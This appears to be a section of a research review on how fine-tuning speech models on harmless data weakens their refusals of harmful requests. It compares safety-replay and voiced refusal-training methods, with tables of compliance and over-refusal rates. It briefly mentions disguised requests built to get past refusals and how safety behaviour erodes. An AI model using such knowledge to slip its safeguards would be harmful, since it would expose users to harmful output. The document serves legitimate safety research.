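In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three speech models on harmless data. Their main dataset has about 6,000 spoken factual questions, such as when scientists developed the polio vaccine, with short written answers. They froze the audio encoders and trained LoRA matrices in the backbones. They then played each model 520 harmful requests, read aloud by a speech synthesiser, and had a classifier label the models' responses.

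The table shows the harmful-compliance rate before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on random samples of the questions.

| Model | Before (%) | After a quarter of the data (%) | After half (%) | After three-quarters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19 | 12.31 | 10.96 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 13.85 | 18.27 | 24.62 |
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 5.38 | 2.88 | 32.69 |

With a quarter of the data, Qwen2.5-Omni's harmful answers rose from one to 27, and Audio Flamingo 3's rose from 40 to 72. Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers fell before it rose, so individual results may be noisy. On a second set of 939 harmful requests, a quarter of the data raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rate from 3.4% to 19.3% but slightly lowered Kimi-Audio's. In the worst case across all the experiments, harmless data raised one model's rate to 87%.

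Ordinary benchmarks would have shown little sign of the weakened refusals. One fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni complied with 30% of the 520 harmful requests, yet its score on spoken reasoning questions rose from 59.5% to 60.2%. Versions of the other two models whose refusals had weakened badly lost 4 to 5 points on those questions. Replay may therefore preserve a model's benchmark scores without preserving its refusals.

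The type of answer in the training data also mattered. After training on a dataset whose answers include written reasoning, both models tested complied with the 520 harmful requests more often by less than one percentage point. Roh and colleagues saw a model begin to comply with a harmful request and then correct itself while reasoning.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Roh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but stop refusing them. They compared each original model's internal activity on requests it refused and requests it answered, and used the difference to measure its tendency to refuse. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, this difference grew strong in the later layers of the original backbone but became much weaker after fine-tuning on speech. The encoders were frozen, so the models received the same representation of each recording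 as before.

A further test supports this conclusion. With a written system prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests, badly affected versions of all three models again complied with less than 1% of the 520 requests. A model that could no longer recognise harm would have had trouble following that instruction. But the test used only harmful requests, so the prompt may have made the models refuse harmless ones too. The internal measure is also weak for Qwen2.5-Omni, because the original model had answered only one harmful request, so one side of the comparison rests on a single example.

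If the model can still recognise harmful requests after speech training, a small amount of safety replay might be enough to preserve refusals, since it would only have to maintain the link between recognising those requests and declining them. This fits the earlier evidence that speech training can hide abilities without erasing them.

### The same content as text

Roh and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on written transcripts of the questions, then tested them on the spoken harmful requests. The text and audio versions used the same selected quarter of the data, so the audio results differ from those for random samples.

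| Model | Before (%) | After training on audio (%) | After training on transcripts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 20.19 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 9.42 | 16.35 |

Training on the written questions made Audio Flamingo 3 safer and Qwen2.5-Omni less safe. Roh and colleagues attribute this to how audio enters each model. Audio Flamingo 3's adapter compresses the encoder's output and, they argue, places speech far from the text on which the backbone learned to refuse. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output on with little change, so speech and text share more of the model's internal space, and training on either can disturb the same refusals. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two models, and the researchers also trained them at different learning rates.

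These results matter for replay because text-only examples update the same backbone that determines whether the model refuses a spoken request. Harmless text in a replay mix could strengthen those refusals in one model and weaken them in another, so a developer cannot assume that general instruction data will leave safety unchanged.

However, the study did not test replay, because it trained on transcripts alone instead of mixing them with speech. The transcripts contained short factual answers and no refusals. The study also did not test typed harmful requests after fine-tuning, so it does not show how much of the damage came from forgetting.

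### Do text refusals carry over to speech?

Refusal training on text probably carries over, at least in part, to spoken requests. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) interfered with signals related to refusal at different points in five speech models and measured the effect on the first word of each answer. Interference had a large effect in the middle and later layers of the language model but little effect where audio enters it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a signal they had found using only typed requests was almost as influential for spoken ones. Refusing spoken requests therefore seems to depend mainly on the inherited text model, which text replay trains directly.

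But the inheritance is unreliable. Before any interference, the models refused very different proportions of the spoken harmful requests:

| Model | Spoken harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87 |
| Ultravox | 83 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68 |
| Voxtral | 60 |

A sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, refused almost none of the requests. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 have the same 7-billion-parameter text backbone, so the 32-point difference between them must come from how their developers added speech and trained the models afterwards. DeSTA2.5 keeps its backbone frozen and cannot have forgotten anything, yet it failed to refuse 13% of the requests. Foo and Lee do not give refusal rates for typed requests, so the backbone may have failed to refuse some of these even as text.

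All the spoken requests were word-for-word readings in one synthetic voice. A model could handle such clear speech almost like a transcript and still do worse with natural speech.

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to audio than to text, while Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to text. The differences were fairly small.

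Vision-language models can keep refusing harmful text without extending those refusals to images. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared vision models with their text backbones on about 20,500 toxic images and matching text descriptions. The vision models handled toxic text about as safely as their backbones but had hardly any defence against the images. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in newer models and narrowed it by adding internal signals taken from successful text refusals. Speech should be an easier case, since a recorded request contains the same words as the typed version.

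### How much safety data text models need

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. Most of the safety examples paired a harmful instruction with a refusal. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the mix, was enough to make the answers substantially less harmful, with no clear loss on general benchmarks. With 2,000, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

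Models trained on harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", still complied more often with harmful instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house." Safety replay prompts should therefore include both questions and instructions.

The models in this study had no previous safety training, so the experiment shows how much data it takes to teach refusals, and keeping existing ones may take less.

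In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) asked which safety examples work best. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20,000 instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. The table compares random safety examples with a selection of only refusals, spread evenly across categories of harm. The test requests were disguised to get around a model's refusals.

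| Safety examples added | Share of the mix | Harmful compliance, random examples (%) | Harmful compliance, balanced refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 58 | about 58 |
| 50 | 0.2% | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 0.7% | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 250 examples. Choosing examples carefully helped most when there were few of them. In a separate test, the best selection of 100 examples reduced an average harm score by 41%, from 2.37 to 1.39 on a scale from 0 to 4. (The paper's abstract gives the added data as 0.05%, but 100 examples in 20,000 is 0.5%.) Over-refusal increased as Pham and colleagues added safety data.

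General instruction data may contain far fewer refusals than this. In the three-stage speech experiment from National Taiwan University, text made up about 0.5% of the examples. If 1% of those text examples had been refusals, refusals would have made up 0.005% of the training data. Developers who want to preserve a model's refusals with so little text would probably have to add refusal examples deliberately.

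The amounts of safety data used for text models are hard to convert to speech training. Adding 500 safety examples to 20,000 instructions is the same ratio as adding 750,000 to a speech dataset of 30 million examples. If the absolute number matters instead, 500 might still be enough. Neither study tested this by varying the size of the main dataset. Replay works by counteracting drift throughout training, which suggests that the ratio matters more, though developers could reach that ratio by repeating a smaller set of safety examples.

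### When the new data are themselves unsafe

Safety replay is much weaker when the new training data include harmful examples. In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to be safe. By default, half of the new data were unsafe. Fine-tuning raised the model's toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.45, and with safe examples mixed in, it still rose to 0.43. When the new data contained both toxic and biased examples, replay reduced the combined score from 0.53 to 0.46.

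Filtering was much more effective. The researchers trained a copy of the model on all the data, then on safe examples, and noted which of the new examples it forgot most. Starting again without those examples lowered the toxicity score to 0.11 without hurting performance on the new task.

The researchers also alternated between training on unsafe data and safety training. Each round of safety training removed the model's bias, but the bias came back as soon as training on the unsafe data resumed. Developers who train speech models in stages should therefore not rely on one round of safety training between stages.

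Speech developers can filter conversations in the same way. Recognition data is harder to filter because an accurate transcript of abusive speech has to include the abuse. Training on such transcripts may affect refusals differently from training on harmful answers, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

### Copying supplied answers or matching the original model

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) provide the most detailed test of safety replay in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three harmless tasks in sequence: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They added the same 500 replay examples to each task's 5,000 examples, so replay made up 9.1% of each mix. The replay examples were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with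 helpful answers.

The loss was

L = L_task + β · L_answers + α · L_match,

where L_answers is ordinary SFT on the supplied answers. L_match is the average squared difference between the current and original models' raw scores for every possible next token. It plays much the same role as the direct KL penalty described earlier. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four versions of the training.

The table shows averages over three task orders. The over-refusal columns use two sets of harmless requests, XSTest and the more difficult OR-Bench-hard.

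| Model and training | Harmful compliance (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B**, original | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Supplied answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Matching the original | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| **Llama-3-8B**, original | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
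| Supplied answers | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Matching the original | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Without replay, both models complied with more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. A drop in over-refusal after fine-tuning can therefore be a warning sign that safety refusals have weakened too.

Matching the original model came closest to preserving its behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused about three-quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Training on supplied answers made both models much stricter. Matching therefore suits developers who are satisfied with the backbone's refusals. If the backbone is unsafe, they need supplied answers and have to watch for over-refusal.

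The researchers used only harmful prompts that the original model had refused, but they took the refusals from a public dataset. They did not try ordinary SFT on the original model's own refusals, which should change its behaviour less, by the earlier argument about self-generated replay.

In a test on Mistral with both losses and two task orders, splitting the replay examples evenly between harmful and harmless requests, instead of the original 70:30, lowered over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard by 11 to 15 points but raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always used 500 replay examples, so they do not show whether fewer would have worked.

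Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without replay, so they could not have revealed the changes in refusals. Internal measurements were also unreliable. Mistral's internal refusal signal stayed much closer to the original under matching than under training on supplied answers, but the model complied with harmful requests far more often after matching. Developers therefore have to test refusals directly.

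Without replay, the order of the tasks also affected the damage. Llama's harmful-compliance rate was 10.4% after training on science questions alone, but averaged 47.7% when science questions came last. Staged speech training could have similar order effects, so a safety test after one stage may not predict the result after the next.

### Safety training on recordings

Developers can also teach refusals through speech. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) did this with three generations of Qwen speech models in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*. They used a speech synthesiser to read aloud questions from BeaverTails, a text safety dataset. Their ordinary SFT used 1,400 questions, some harmful and some harmless, with safe written answers.

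This gave poor results, reducing harmful compliance in some settings but raising it in others. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Omni, along with four alternatives.

| Training | Spoken question, typed instruction (%) | Typed only (%) | Spoken only (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary SFT | 34.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| First word, matched harmless questions | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
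| First word, unrelated harmless questions | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Refusing partway through an answer | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 34.2 |
| Reshaping internal vectors | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The first three numeric columns show harmful-compliance rates. After ordinary SFT, the rates for typed requests also rose in the two older models, from 19.5% to 36.3% in Qwen-Audio and from 10.9% to 36.1% in Qwen2-Audio. Yang and colleagues blame the lack of safety data designed for speech models and for every combination of typed and spoken input.

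The composition of the dataset may also have contributed. A safe answer isn't necessarily a refusal, and Pham and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests protected a text model better than other kinds of safe answer. Over-refusal also fell in all three Qwen models, as it did in the text models that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained without replay. This suggests the dataset may have trained the models mainly to answer questions.

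The alternatives were safer but sometimes much too cautious. Two of them trained only the first word of the answer, so that the models began with "I", as in "I'm sorry", for harmful questions and with their usual opening for harmless ones. Pairing each harmful question with a harmless version that differed by a few words helped. For example, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats was paired with one about teaching it to befriend them. Another method trained the models to switch to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. Across the three models, over-refusal with these methods ranged from 6% to 85%.

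The researchers' preferred method moves the model's internal vectors for harmful questions towards those that lead to refusals, moves the vectors for harmless questions the other way, and penalises large changes to the weights. It does not train on written answers. Over-refusal rose by an average of only 0.88 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-Omni's score for spoken conversation barely changed, from 5.59 to 5.53 out of 10.

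These methods used recorded questions with typed instructions, but they also made the models safer on fully typed requests, so safety training can carry over from speech to text. The ordinary SFT results show that damage from a poorly chosen dataset can carry over too.

### Written safety data, voiced safety data or both

None of these studies compares training a chat model on written safety data, a voiced version of the same data, and both together. The closest comparison comes from *OmniGuard* (2025), which trained a guard model, meaning one that judges whether content is unsafe but does not answer requests. Leaving written examples out of its training made it worse at judging audio, even though the training still included a voiced version of a text safety dataset. Written and voiced versions of the same content can evidently support each other, though the result might differ for a model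 that has to refuse.

Written safety data is the easier option, whether it comes from the backbone's original training or from refusals the backbone generates. It should preserve refusals of typed requests, and evidence from Foo and Lee suggests it could also help with spoken requests, but it never trains the model to refuse a request that arrives as audio.

Voiced data fills that gap, and the method Peng and colleagues used to turn typed prompts into speech would work here too. Developers could then pair the same refusal with typed, spoken and mixed versions of a harmful request. They would need several voices and some natural recordings, or the model might learn to associate refusals with one synthetic voice. They would also need voiced versions of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or the model could learn to refuse requests because they are spoken.

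Using both text and voiced refusal examples is the most cautious choice, but each example takes space in the training mix, and too many can make the model refuse harmless requests. Developers could keep the total fixed and voice half of the examples instead of adding a voiced copy of every one.

An experiment could settle the choice between written and voiced safety data by training four copies of one chat model on the same speech data. One copy would receive no safety data, and the others would receive the same number of safety examples in written form, voiced form or an even mix. Researchers would test each copy on harmful and harmless requests, both typed and spoken, using voices not heard in training. They would also test the original model on the typed requests, to distinguish forgetting how to refuse from failing to carry refusals over to speech. If the copy trained on written examples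 complied with typed harmful requests as often as the original model did, but complied with spoken ones more often, adding more written examples would probably not fix the difference, and developers would need to voice some of them.
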